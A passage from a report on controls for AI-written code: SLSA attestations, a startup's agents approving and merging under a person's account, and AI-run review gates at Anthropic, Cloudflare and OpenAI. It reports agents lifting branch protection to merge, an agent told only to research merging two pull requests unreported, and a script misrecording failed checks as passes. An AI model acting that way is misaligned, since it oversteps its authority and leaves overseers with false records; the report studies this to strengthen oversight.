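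A determined company might still call its AI reviewer a trusted robot and exempt whatever it approves. The wording of the exception would allow this, but it would be hard to reconcile with the definition of a trusted robot, which requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. An author who can rewrite Copilot's instructions on the branch under review comes close to having that influence. The company would also be using an exception meant for narrow, predictable jobs to remove the two-person rule from most of its code.

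Level 4 is meant to make it harder for one insider to change the software maliciously, as well as to improve the code. The human-only rule serves the first aim, because an insider who controls an AI reviewer's instructions can get its approval without an accomplice, but would have to deceive or recruit a second person. One fair objection is that a person who approves without reading satisfies the rule, while an AI reviewer that finds a real fault doesn't count. An engineer who uploads an agent's code under her own name also counts as the first trusted person, even if she hasn't read it. The argument for the rule is weaker for ordinary bugs, and a company might sensibly want both an AI reviewer and a second person.

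SLSA also requires reviewers to approve the final revision. Their approval holds only for a particular context, such as one branch of one repository, so moving reviewed code elsewhere generally requires another review. The organisation must also show that it enforced each control continuously. If someone adds a revision while a control is switched off, the record of continuous enforcement has to start again from a later revision. By that standard, administrators at Manji's startup would have broken the record each time they switched off the gate for a merge.

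### A signed statement for the deployment system

The program that installs a new version on a company's servers needs a way to check that the code passed the gate. It could query GitHub each time, but an outside customer making the same check may not have access to the company's repository settings. An attestation records the claim that the code passed in a signed file that can accompany the software. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how software was made. An in-toto statement names its subject, such as one revision, and contains a claim about it. The issuer signs the statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it.

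SLSA uses this format for a summary in which an issuer, such as the repository's host, certifies the level that a revision has reached. Its published example has the following fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Use before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | in-toto statement, version 1 | Identifies the format |
| `subject.digest` | A commit hash beginning 9a04d1ee | Must match the revision about to be installed |
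| `subject.uri` | A link to that commit | Helps a person investigate a failed check |
| `sourceRefs` | The branches main and release_1.0 | Must include a branch that the company allows |
| `predicateType` | Verification summary, version 1 | Identifies the kind of claim |
| `verifier.id` | A made-up verification service | Must be an issuer that the company trusts |
| `timeVerified` | 12 April 1985, a placeholder | Gives the age of the claim |
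| `resourceUri` | The repository hello-world | Must be the expected repository |
| `policy.uri` | A link to a policy | Identifies the rules that the issuer applied |
| `verificationResult` | PASSED | Must be a pass |
| `verifiedLevels` | Source level 3 | Must reach the company's minimum |

For the invoice fix, the deployment system would first check the signature against the trusted issuer's public key. It would then compare the hash in the statement with the hash of the revision to be installed. If an agent had changed the code after the approval, the hashes would not match and the system would refuse to install the revision. The remaining checks would reject, for example, a genuine attestation for a revision from an experimental branch.

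The example doesn't name a reviewer, and level 3 doesn't require a second person. A company that wanted to require human review would need level 4, but the standard's list of permitted values for this field stops at level 3, apparently by oversight. The company could instead add its own property, such as ORG_SOURCE_TWO_HUMANS. SLSA lets each organisation define these labels, so a customer would have to read the company's definition before relying on one.

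Separate attestations can record who reviewed the code, which tests ran and how each participant logged in. SLSA leaves their format to the repository host because hosts work in different ways. The attestations are only as accurate as the host's records. If an agent approves a change through an engineer's account, the host may issue a validly signed attestation that the engineer approved it.

The example has no field for an expiry date or a revocation. A company can still make statements expire by having its deployment system reject any whose `timeVerified` is more than, say, seven days old. The issuer would then have to check the revision again and sign a new statement. But a new date proves little if the issuer only confirms that the old approval is still on file. SLSA's summaries also don't show how long the controls have been running without a break, though the standard lists this as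 a possible addition.

Withdrawing approval is harder because any saved copy of an old statement still has a valid signature. Suppose the company discovers on Tuesday that the invoice query exposes other customers' data. The issuer could publish a new statement with a failing result, but a system that had only Monday's passing statement would still accept the code. The company therefore needs a list of withdrawn revisions that every deployment system checks before installing anything. As a last resort, the company could stop trusting the issuer's key, as browser makers do with issuers of web certificates, but that would also invalidate the issuer's sound attestations.

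Deleting the faulty revision from the repository's history wouldn't solve the problem. Git computes each revision's hash partly from the one before it, so deleting one changes the hash of every revision built on it and may break other software that refers to those revisions. SLSA allows such deletions only for legal or privacy reasons. Copies of the code may also remain in backups and on developers' machines. If a second team had copied the eleven lines into another product, checking a list of withdrawn hashes wouldn't find them, because they would belong to a revision with a different hash. Someone would have to search the company's other code for the query itself.

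## A London startup: approvals that agents submitted as a person

GitHub's rules apply to accounts, so a team whose agents work through people's accounts can satisfy every rule and still be unable to tell whether a person approved the code. Bashi AI, the London startup that Manji describes, had this problem in September 2026. It is building a platform that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Prospective clients asked how it protected those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had to explain how every change had reached the product.

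The engineering team has three people. Manji, the technical lead, sets priorities and writes the briefs that start agent sessions. The other two are software engineers who review pull requests and write code, also with agents. All the agents run on Claude Code. Manji ran many sessions in parallel under his own GitHub login. Some wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another handled the merges.

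The company merged 786 pull requests in the twelve weeks from 21 July to 16 October, and Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Only 229 carried an explicit marker. He inferred that agents had submitted the other 428 because his account had opened them, and saved session transcripts confirmed this for 330 of the 342 he could check. Manji is hardly neutral, since he ran the agents he was studying, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. But his findings are easier to believe because most of them reflect badly on his own practice.

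### What SOC 2 asks for

The SOC 2 standard is voluntary and comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose members write the audit report that clients rely on. According to TechTarget's *What is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)?*, a company's compliance requirements depend on its own stated objectives. Two companies with SOC 2 reports may therefore control their code quite differently.

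AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists "points of focus", or important characteristics, for the change-management criterion, CC8.1. They include authorising a change before development starts, testing and approving it before it takes effect, and having a process for emergencies.

The 2020 text does not require the approver to be someone other than the author. AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* interprets the new version to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) points out that the criterion itself did not change. Manji is therefore probably right that CC8.1 doesn't strictly require review by a second person, but a company without such review should expect questions.

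Bashi chose second-person review as its evidence. It required every change to the main branch and every release to production to go through a pull request that someone other than the author had approved and that had passed a check called "test".

### Recomputing the gate

GitHub enforces such a rule only while administrators leave it on, and only on the branches they have chosen. Manji therefore went back over every merge and worked out from GitHub's records whether the evidence had been in place at the time. His procedure for one pull request is as follows:

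1. Take the hash of the last revision before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, submitted before the merge from an account other than the author's. Ignore any approval that has since lapsed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later verdict.
3. Find all runs of the required check on that revision that started before the merge, and take the latest.
4. Pass the merge only if there is such an approval and the check run succeeded and finished before the merge.

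GitHub by default returns only the latest attempt at a check. If a change was merged despite a failed test and the test passed on a later rerun, a script that relied on this default would retrieve only the pass. To avoid this, Manji retrieved every attempt.

Pull request 1337, which restyled the product's front end, reached main on 14 October. An engineer approved its final revision at 17:51:59. The required check ran on the same revision from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30, which was quick because it only collects the results of finished test jobs. The merge followed at 18:06:44, so the evidence was complete. Pull request 1344, part of the same restyle, merged into a working branch at 17:16:56 that day. Its approval was for an earlier revision, and the check on the merged revision started more than ten minutes after the merge. It therefore fails both the approval and the check requirements, even though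 the tests later passed.

The results below leave out automated dependency updates.

| Period | Merges | Approval of merged revision | Check passed on merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

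During setup the tests nearly always passed, but 264 merges had no prior approval from anyone except the author, and another 22 had such approval only for an earlier revision. Administrators could still merge without approval, and the company had not yet adopted its rule. In the transition period, 18 merges lacked some of the evidence. Reviewers approved 14 of them afterwards and never approved the other four.

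GitHub should produce a perfect score on main whenever enforcement is on, so the recomputation mainly confirms that nobody switched enforcement off. The enforced period also lasted only two weeks.

### The account and the decider

The 263 merges with perfect records include the 71 whose only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji established this by searching the transcripts for approval commands and matching them to events on GitHub. From 28 September, his account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, and agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals. Most went through a script that approved a change only if all its checks had passed.

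Manji made some of the decisions himself and a session passed them on. He left others to a session with instructions to review the change adversarially. He didn't note which were which, and GitHub has no field for it, so the records don't show how many of the 71 changes were accepted without a person's decision.

Unlike GitHub, the transcripts show which session sent an approval, but they don't establish who made the decision. Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, so an auditor who arrived six months later might find only 71 approvals under the technical lead's name.

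In 57 of the 71 cases, the change carried markers showing that an engineer's agent had helped build it. Another agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one colleague approving another's work. Both agents ran on Claude Code, so by IEEE's measures the reviewer had little technical independence from the author.

The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, and Manji's sessions had opened 185 of those pull requests. He had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so agents may have had a part in these approvals too. One engineer told him that review agents read the changed lines, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. When Manji asked whether they read and understood every changed line, this engineer gave a rating of 3 out of 5 and the other gave 4. This is limited evidence because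 only two people answered, and they were answering their own manager, though they had no obvious reason to understate their diligence.

Both engineers said review was useful when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automatic checks. Reading only the changed lines added little, which fits the earlier argument that human reviewers are useful mainly because they know the context.

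Public repositories pose a similar problem. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes executing a merge from deciding to merge. Among 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, automated accounts merged only 54. In 33 of these, a person had finished reviewing before the bot merged, so the bot was only carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have decided to merge them, or a person may have set GitHub to merge once the tests passed. The paper therefore treats 21 merges, or 0.07% of the pull requests, as the most that agents could have decided alone.

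That ceiling holds only if agents use their own accounts. Chung and Hassan identified agents by GitHub's "Bot" label or by words such as "copilot" in the login name, so they would have counted every merge from Manji's account as human, although agent sessions issued most of them. The error may be small in their data, which comes mostly from mid-2025 and from public projects where agents often have visible identities. Nobody seems to know how common shared accounts are in private companies.

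Giving agents their own accounts would still not show what a human approver had checked. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding tools with the legal terms of seven providers. The terms make users responsible for verifying what the tools produce, but they found no record in the documented workflow that would show a user had done so. Their sharpest example is the coding tool Cursor, whose terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates changes itself and approves those below a risk threshold set by the user. The paper's claims that something was missing from the documents call for some caution, because other readers refuted five of the eight. Still, it's hard to think of a field on an approval that could show what the approver understood.

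### Where the evidence was missing

Most of the merges that broke Bashi's rule happened while enforcement was off. On 25 September an agent session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. The following week the team declared an emergency to fix security problems, and scripts suspended enforcement before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards.

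Agents made every change to the protection settings that appears in the transcripts, though these would not show a change made by hand on GitHub's website. Manji's account could approve code, merge it and change the rules for both, so any session using the account could do the same. Administrators have always been able to override their own controls, but agents made this so quick that a script could do it for each merge.

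On 1 October, while enforcement was off, the merge script wrongly recorded four merges as passing. A failed job had run again, and the script used the pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required check. Three of the merges had failed that check, and on the fourth it had not started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so the changes may have been harmless, but the company's change log was wrong about all four.

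The front-end restyle of 14 October shows how outdated approvals can be used to merge changes on branches outside the gate. Agents had built the restyle as a chain of eight pull requests, each based on the one below. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each. An agent then merged the upper seven, from the top down. Each merge changed the revision of the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged on approvals of earlier revisions, before their tests had started.

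GitHub then cancelled the approval of the bottom pull request, number 1337, and the engineer had to approve the combined change before it could enter main. The company intended this. But the combined change had 1,325 lines in 56 files, and the record does not show whether the engineer examined it as closely as the separate parts.

A conditional approval can also be counted as a full one. On 16 October an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as full approvals, and Manji's account merged the pull requests before the condition was met. The engineer later submitted one of the fixes separately. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should request changes instead of approving.

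Written instructions to the agents gave weak protection. In August, an agent told to do research and nothing else merged two pull requests, and the team learned of it from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections the team had written for its agents. Technical controls fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 were only text.

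### Approvals that lapsed

Tying approvals to revisions worked well on the protected branches. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because a later commit had changed the pull request. This affected 84 of 332 pull requests, about a quarter. For 83 of these, reviewers approved the final revision before it was merged. The exception was a production release during the security emergency, which was approved five hours late.

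How much the new approvals are worth depends partly on why the earlier ones were dismissed. In 29 cases, the later commit only brought the branch up to date with main. In 51, someone had rewritten the branch's history, so it no longer contained the approved revision. The other 26 cases involved new commits on top of the approved one and most clearly called for another review.

If approvals had not been dismissed, a quarter of the pull requests could have reached main with an approval for code that differed from what was merged. But reviewers can approve again without reviewing the code again. One engineer said that approving again after an update that left the changed lines untouched took "close to zero" effort. That is reasonable if the update has no effect on the change, but nobody could assume this for the bookkeeping company's three-week-old invoice fix.

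Dismissed approvals also remain visible in a pull request's history, and an auditor who counts approvals from an exported history has to leave them out. GitHub dismissed no approvals on the working branches, so the superseded approvals in the restyle still look valid.

### Remedies

Manji proposes a list of remedies, but his team had adopted very few of them by 19 October, three days after the study ended.

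| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Have the merge script read the required check on the exact revision | In use, introduced after the misread result |
| Recompute the gate regularly and report the result for each branch | Done once, for the study |
| Ask reviewers periodically what they read and what they leave to agents | Done once, for the study |
| Give agents their own identities and require approval from a human code owner | Planned before the audit |
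| Require someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest push | Planned before the audit |
| Name the agent session in every review and merge message | Planned before the audit |
| Decide which branches the gate covers, and extend the rules if necessary | Planned before the audit |
| Log every change to the protection settings, with its author and reason | Proposed |

Separate identities are the most important of these, but they would not be enough alone, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. Manji would therefore list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval, so agents could comment but their approvals would not count. He would also let only people change the protection settings.

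Naming the session in a review is of limited help, because if an agent writes the name itself, the reader has only the agent's word for it. The same applies to any record of who made a decision. Manji would trust such a record only if it came through a channel that agents cannot use, such as a person's approval from a login that no agent holds.

This would take up his time. His sessions submitted approvals for 86 pull requests in less than three weeks, or roughly 30 a week, and he would have to handle these himself or pass them to two engineers who already do most of the approving. He might end up clicking "approve" on an agent's recommendation without reading the code. GitHub's record would then correctly show that a person made the decision, which would improve accountability but not necessarily the code. Manji suggests that a team should also state what a person's approval means. One engineer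 says that at Bashi it means the reviewer has validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, but has not necessarily read every line.

### The auditor's view

No auditor has assessed Bashi's evidence yet. Manji expects an auditor to look at changes that reached production. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had done so. The auditor would presumably assume that Manji had submitted those approvals himself unless the company explained otherwise, so Manji intends to disclose the practice in the description of the company's systems.

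Under Wolf & Company's reading, nobody may approve their own work. If an auditor applies that reading, the verdict on the 71 changes may depend on how the auditor regards an agent. If an agent counts as an extension of the person directing it, an engineer wrote each change and Manji approved it, so the duties were separate. But if the control requires a person's judgment, Manji would have to show that he exercised it, and he cannot do so for these merges. AICPA's criteria, at least in the 2020 text, were written before this question arose.

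The merges made during the security emergency raise the more familiar issue of how to approve urgent changes. AICPA expects companies to have a process for such changes, and that process should include approval. Manji thinks an auditor would distinguish between the merges that were approved late under a recorded emergency procedure and the four that were never approved.

Bashi is one small company with one repository, so its figure of 71 in 263 cannot be generalized to other firms. Manji plans to release the script that recomputes the gate, but not the company's code or transcripts. Other companies could run the script on their own repositories to find merges without proper evidence. However, it reads only GitHub's records, and it finds nothing wrong on Bashi's main branch after 3 October. Those companies would also need to have kept their agents' transcripts to count the approvals the agents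 had submitted.

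## Anthropic and Cloudflare: gates run by AI reviewers

At Bashi, agents approved changes under a person's name, and nobody could tell afterwards which changes the person had judged. The team behind Anthropic's Claude Code openly allows some changes to be approved without a person. Claude writes about 90% of that product's code. The team wants most pull requests to need attention from at most one person, who may be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

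Volume is the main reason. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 30,000 changes Anthropic was merging daily by September would take about 625 reviewers working eight hours a day. Claude Code's own repository is under similar pressure.

### Review before and after the pull request

Anthropic described the team's process in a post of 15 October 2026, which @IT, a Japanese technology news site, summarised in detail. Most review now happens before a pull request exists. The engineer gives Claude ways to check its own work, such as tests, a build or screenshots to compare with the design, and asks to see the results. Another agent then reviews the changed lines without seeing the first agent's conversation. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that self-checking makes the final result two to three times better, though this seems hard to measure.

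Once the pull request is open, the required checks run, including tests on every platform, a build, and linters, which are programs that look for suspicious patterns in code. Several Claude agents also search for bugs in parallel, comparing the change with its stated purpose and with the whole repository. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts a comment only if enough of them agree. Voting should reduce false alarms, but it can also discard a real bug that only one agent noticed.

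The comments appear in order of severity, each tagged as important, a nit (a minor issue) or pre-existing (the bug was there before the change). A separate review looks for security flaws. Any open finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason. A team copying this rule should decide whether the author's agent may close a discussion, because an agent can always produce a plausible reason.

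Trivial comments create more work when the author is an agent, because it acts on all of them and each correction triggers another review. One pull request for an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of review in a night. About 59% of the lines the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so it was mostly finding old bugs a few at a time. One clean AI review therefore does not prove that code is sound.

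The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Checking less carefully is the easiest way to shorten a review, so the team also tracks how many known bugs the reviewer finds.

### Risk levels and the second classifier

A classifier reads each change and assigns a risk level, which determines how many people must approve it.

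| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automatic and security reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the model's standing instructions | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

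A feature flag is a switch that turns a feature on for chosen users without a new release. Code owners decide which low-risk changes may merge on automatic checks alone, but changes to some parts of the code always need a human reviewer.

A second classifier checks whether a change needs another person's opinion even when its risk level doesn't require one. This guards against the most dangerous mistake the first classifier can make, rating a risky change as low risk. The second classifier adds less protection if both make the same mistakes, which a misleading description might cause.

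After approval, a merge queue runs all the checks again on the latest main branch with the change applied. This catches two changes that work separately but fail together, if a test covers the combination. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag, then to customers on the "latest" release channel, and finally to those on "stable". The author and an engineer on call for the week watch for problems and can switch off a flag without deploying anything.

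One low-risk change began when documentation for Anthropic's Analytics API (an interface for retrieving usage data) confused a customer by implying that an administrator's key could fetch data for Pro and Team plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another of the company's agents, whether a fix was under way, and the agent opened a pull request to correct the page. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), the AI review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, the automatic approval policy passed the change, and it merged that evening. If the documentation reviewer was a person, then someone read the change, though its low risk level didn't require that.

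Suppose an engineer wants Claude Code to run certain harmless commands on a user's computer without asking permission, and the classifier rates this change as high-risk. Claude writes the list of commands and tests them. One of the parallel reviewers then reports that someone could add a command that deletes files to the same line as a harmless one. The other agents agree, Claude fixes the fault, and the change passes the security review. Two people must still approve it, and they can ask whether these commands should be exempt at all, which no test can settle. The change then goes to employees behind a flag. If one of them loses a file, the team can switch the flag off within minutes, but this won't restore the file.

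The invoice fix is an ordinary product change, so it would probably count as medium risk and need one approval. The approver might be the engineer who asked for the fix, if Anthropic counts authors towards the requirement, as its stated goal suggests. GitHub's rule for Copilot sensibly excludes the person who assigned the task.

Nobody on the team has a complete picture of how Claude Code works, and its members say they don't need one. Critics of AI review warn about this loss, but the team has also accepted it. When members want to understand part of the code, they ask Claude to explain it, which takes minutes. Unlike a stale wiki, the explanation reflects the current code, but it doesn't cover what customers need from the code. Whoever merges a change remains responsible for it, under the motto "You land it, you own it".

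### Twice the merges, fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into the Claude Code repository more than doubled, while the share that were reverted fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that nobody has checked them independently. There was also no comparison group, so better models, smaller pull requests or a larger share of documentation fixes could have lowered the revert rate without any improvement in the gate.

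Since both figures are relative, the number of reverts may have risen. If the team reverted 50 of 1,000 changes in June, then exactly twice as many merges and a 40% lower revert rate in September would mean 60 reverts out of 2,000. Users would have encountered more faulty changes that month, even though each change was less likely to be faulty.

Changes merged in September also had less time to fail. By the date of the post, a change from early June had been in the code for over four months and one from late September for about two weeks. Unless the team counted only reverts within a fixed period, this alone would make the recent months look better. Counting reverts also misses some failures, because the team's safeguards let engineers deal with a fault by switching off a flag or shipping a small correction instead.

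Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites an analysis of about 22,000 developers by the software company Faros AI, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, AI-approved changes ship five times faster than human-approved ones and are reverted less often, according to ZURB's *intercom ai approved code ships five times faster with fewer reverts*. But Intercom uses a risk score to assign reviewers, so the AI presumably gets the easier changes, as it did at Vercel.

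The Claude Code team also tests its AI reviewer every day on a collection of pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted. Engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug and its location. The team measures the reviewer's score whenever it changes the instructions, tools or model. This test is close to the planted-fault test suggested earlier for a reviewer that shares the author's model. The share of these bugs that the reviewer catches would be stronger evidence for the gate than the revert rate, though the collection contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

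In March, ClaudeOfficial, Anthropic's account on Reddit, reported that engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure measures false alarms, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. In the same post, the account reported that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%, which suggests that the reviewer found problems people had been overlooking.

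Anthropic does not yet have a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. They are right, because if the classifier has been rating the risk of one kind of change too low, reverting a single bad change doesn't stop the classifier from clearing similar ones. The team would also need a record of every change the classifier had cleared, so that people could go back and review them.

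### A fault that waited more than three months

A circuit breaker reacts to failures that people have noticed, and Microsoft's outage of November 2026 shows how long that can take. *Microsoft Outage Explained* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 12 November. British hospitals cancelled some operations. Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", so the case is relevant here only for what it shows about measuring failures.

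Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu* (2026) reproduces a summary of the causes published by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on its gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to the right service. The fix contained a fault that, under certain loads, made tasks inside a server queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks, saw no problems, and ran it worldwide for more than three months.

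The load tests had missed the fault because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly weaker machines, while the problem was worse on newer servers with more processor cores. On 12 November, Teams traffic moved to the gateway that also served email while nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. When American traffic peaked, servers began to fail and their load moved to the others. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that the failures spread across the fleet in less than two hours.

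Until that day, the July change would have counted as a success in any revert statistic. A staged release like Anthropic's might not have caught it either, since each stage can reveal only the faults that its users trigger. An AI reviewer might have noticed the queue for a shared resource. Anthropic reported in March that its reviewer had found a latent fault in code next to a change, where a person scanning the changed lines would not have looked. But the code doesn't show the machines or the traffic, which determine whether a queue is harmless.

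The fault's age also made it harder to remove. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft's usual rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier, so engineers had to build an update that restored the old code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* adds that they then had to take each server out of service and restart it twice. The Claude Code team relies on fast rollback to fix what its reviews miss. That works well for a fault that appears within days, but after three months other changes may depend on the faulty one.

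### Claude Ship: selling the gate to customers

Anthropic began offering customers a similar gate, Claude Ship, on 23 November 2026. It combines the existing Code Review with two new agents, both in beta. Claude Approvals can approve code changes. PR Steward fixes failed checks, merge conflicts and problems reviewers raise, but cannot approve or merge anything.

The customer's team writes the policy for Claude Approvals in ordinary language and stores it in a file with the code. Claude may approve any change the policy allows, and the policy can send other changes to a person. The policy can use Code Review's findings and the results of classifiers. Help Net Security describes these classifiers as the team's own, while The Tech Portal describes them as Anthropic's. According to Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, teams can also decide whether a change's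 author counts towards the required human approvals. If the author counts and the policy requires only one human approval, the engineer who requested the invoice fix could supply it herself.

Once a pull request is open, it can merge without a person reading it or taking any action if the policy lets Claude approve the change, the repository's branch rules require only Claude's approval and passing checks, and the team has turned on GitHub's automatic merging or a merge queue. PR Steward may also have rewritten part of the change before the merge.

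A policy written in ordinary language is easy to adopt but hard to interpret precisely. The bookkeeping company might write that Claude may approve small bug fixes but must ask a person about anything affecting customers' privacy. The invoice fix is eleven lines long, and its description mentions only missing invoices. To see that the privacy rule applies, Claude would have to notice that the fix removed a condition from the query.

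Claude Approvals works only if the policy file is on the repository's default branch, usually main. If Claude also reads the policy from there, authors can't loosen it within the pull request being reviewed, as they can with Copilot's instructions. They could still loosen it for later changes through a separate pull request, so a sensible team would require a named person's approval for any edit to that file.

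Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which Claude reports which changes it would have approved without approving any. A team could compare those reports with its own reviewers' decisions for a month, looking especially at changes that Claude would have approved and a person blocked. The comparison is only as reliable as the human reviewers, so if they approve half their queue without comment, their agreement with Claude means little.

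Anthropic's position on AI approval has changed quickly. In March it said of Code Review, "It won't approve PRs. That's still a human call." In August it wrote that humans still took part in reviews and approvals, but that loops of agents also drove this work. By October its own team was merging low-risk changes without human approval, and in November it was selling a way to do this.

Anthropic's guidance to customers is stricter about what a human approval requires. Its *AI in the PR review loop* says the roles of author and approver stay separate only if the rules require a person's approval. It recommends protections much like Manji's, including human code owners for every file and no agent access to the owners' credentials. A company that follows this advice for every file can still use Claude Approvals, but a person will have to review every change before it merges.

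### When one vendor supplies author and reviewer

A customer that uses Claude Code with Claude Ship gets the author, the reviewer and the approver from one company. Evidence on similar models suggests that these models share some blind spots, so the reviewer may pass faults that the author tends to write. Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it earns money when Claude writes code and again when Claude reviews it, and a gate that held back too many changes would make both services less attractive.

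Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, but the design of its review is a partial answer. Agents start in a fresh context, several of them search from different angles, and others try to refute what they find. One developer's account supports this design to some degree. In Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline*, a model wrote code that would have let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier in the request, and another instance of the same model caught the fault. The fault is similar to the one in the invoice query, and its discovery shows that review can be useful even when the writer and reviewer share a model. This is a single case, though, and the developer couldn't count the faults that both instances missed.

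Anthropic also presents AI review as one check among several. Tests, branch rules and human approvals still apply if the customer keeps them, and the company warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The warning is fair, but customers have to find out for themselves how often Claude Ship misses problems. Claude Ship also reviews code written with other companies' tools, so customers could reduce their dependence on one vendor by having another vendor's model write the code and Claude review it.

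The commercial conflict is harder to remove. Code Review generally costs $15 to $25 per pull request, and more for large or complex ones, so customers can set a monthly spending limit. A team that reaches its limit before the month ends has to pay more, wait, or merge without the review. If that team also sets the limit, the reviewer lacks financial independence in IEEE's sense.

### Cloudflare's specialists and coordinator

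Cloudflare built its own AI code reviewer, which can use models from several providers. Its engineers had often waited hours for a colleague to start reviewing a change. The company tried commercial review tools and found them too inflexible, then gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that replaced this approach in the spring.

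When an engineer opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request), a coordinating agent launches up to seven specialised reviewers, who cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and Cloudflare's engineering rulebook. Each works in a separate session with its own instructions and can read files and search the code as it sees fit. The coordinator removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system approves clean code and blocks the merge if it finds a serious problem.

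Cloudflare's system differs from the Claude Code team's mainly in how it filters findings. Anthropic has other agents vote on every finding, while Cloudflare relies on the coordinator's judgment. The coordinator may therefore rate the missing condition in the invoice query as minor even if a specialist correctly identifies it. But a real fault that only the security specialist notices doesn't need support from six reviewers who were looking for other things.

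Cloudflare has divided the models into tiers, with fallbacks, and can change the model behind each reviewer from a central service. It could therefore assign the security review to a model from a different company than the model that wrote the code, which Copilot's customers cannot do. But two approvals from the same reviewer may come from different models. Each approval should record which model issued it, so that people know which approvals to recheck if a model turns out to be unreliable.

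Cloudflare says its system has handled tens of thousands of merge requests and flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy". Like Anthropic's results, this is the company's assessment of its own tool. Cloudflare calls the AI review an initial pass, which suggests that people often look at the change afterwards. The AI's approval may therefore be less decisive than one from Claude Approvals in a repository with automatic merging.

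A gate that can block merges also needs a way for people to overrule it, since a false alarm during an outage could delay the repair. Bashi's experience suggests logging every override and preventing agents from issuing one.

Cloudflare's system stops the review if it can't connect to GitLab, but continues if it can't fetch a template during setup. Continuing is convenient and usually harmless, but an approval from an incomplete review could look the same as one from a full review. The approval of the invoice fix should list the specialist reviewers that ran, so that anyone relying on it can see whether the security reviewer was included.

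## OpenAI's code reviewer and the evidence on shared errors

Cloudflare can assign a review to a different model from the one that wrote the code, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same underlying model to write and review changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains how OpenAI built the reviewer and gives some evidence on whether it does worse with Codex's code than with people's.

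OpenAI's code reviewer was already reviewing most of the company's pull requests when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*. By the end of November it reviewed all of them, according to a talk by Trębacz (2025) with the same title as the post. By October, outside users were sending it more than 100,000 pull requests a day.

### Training a reviewer inside Codex

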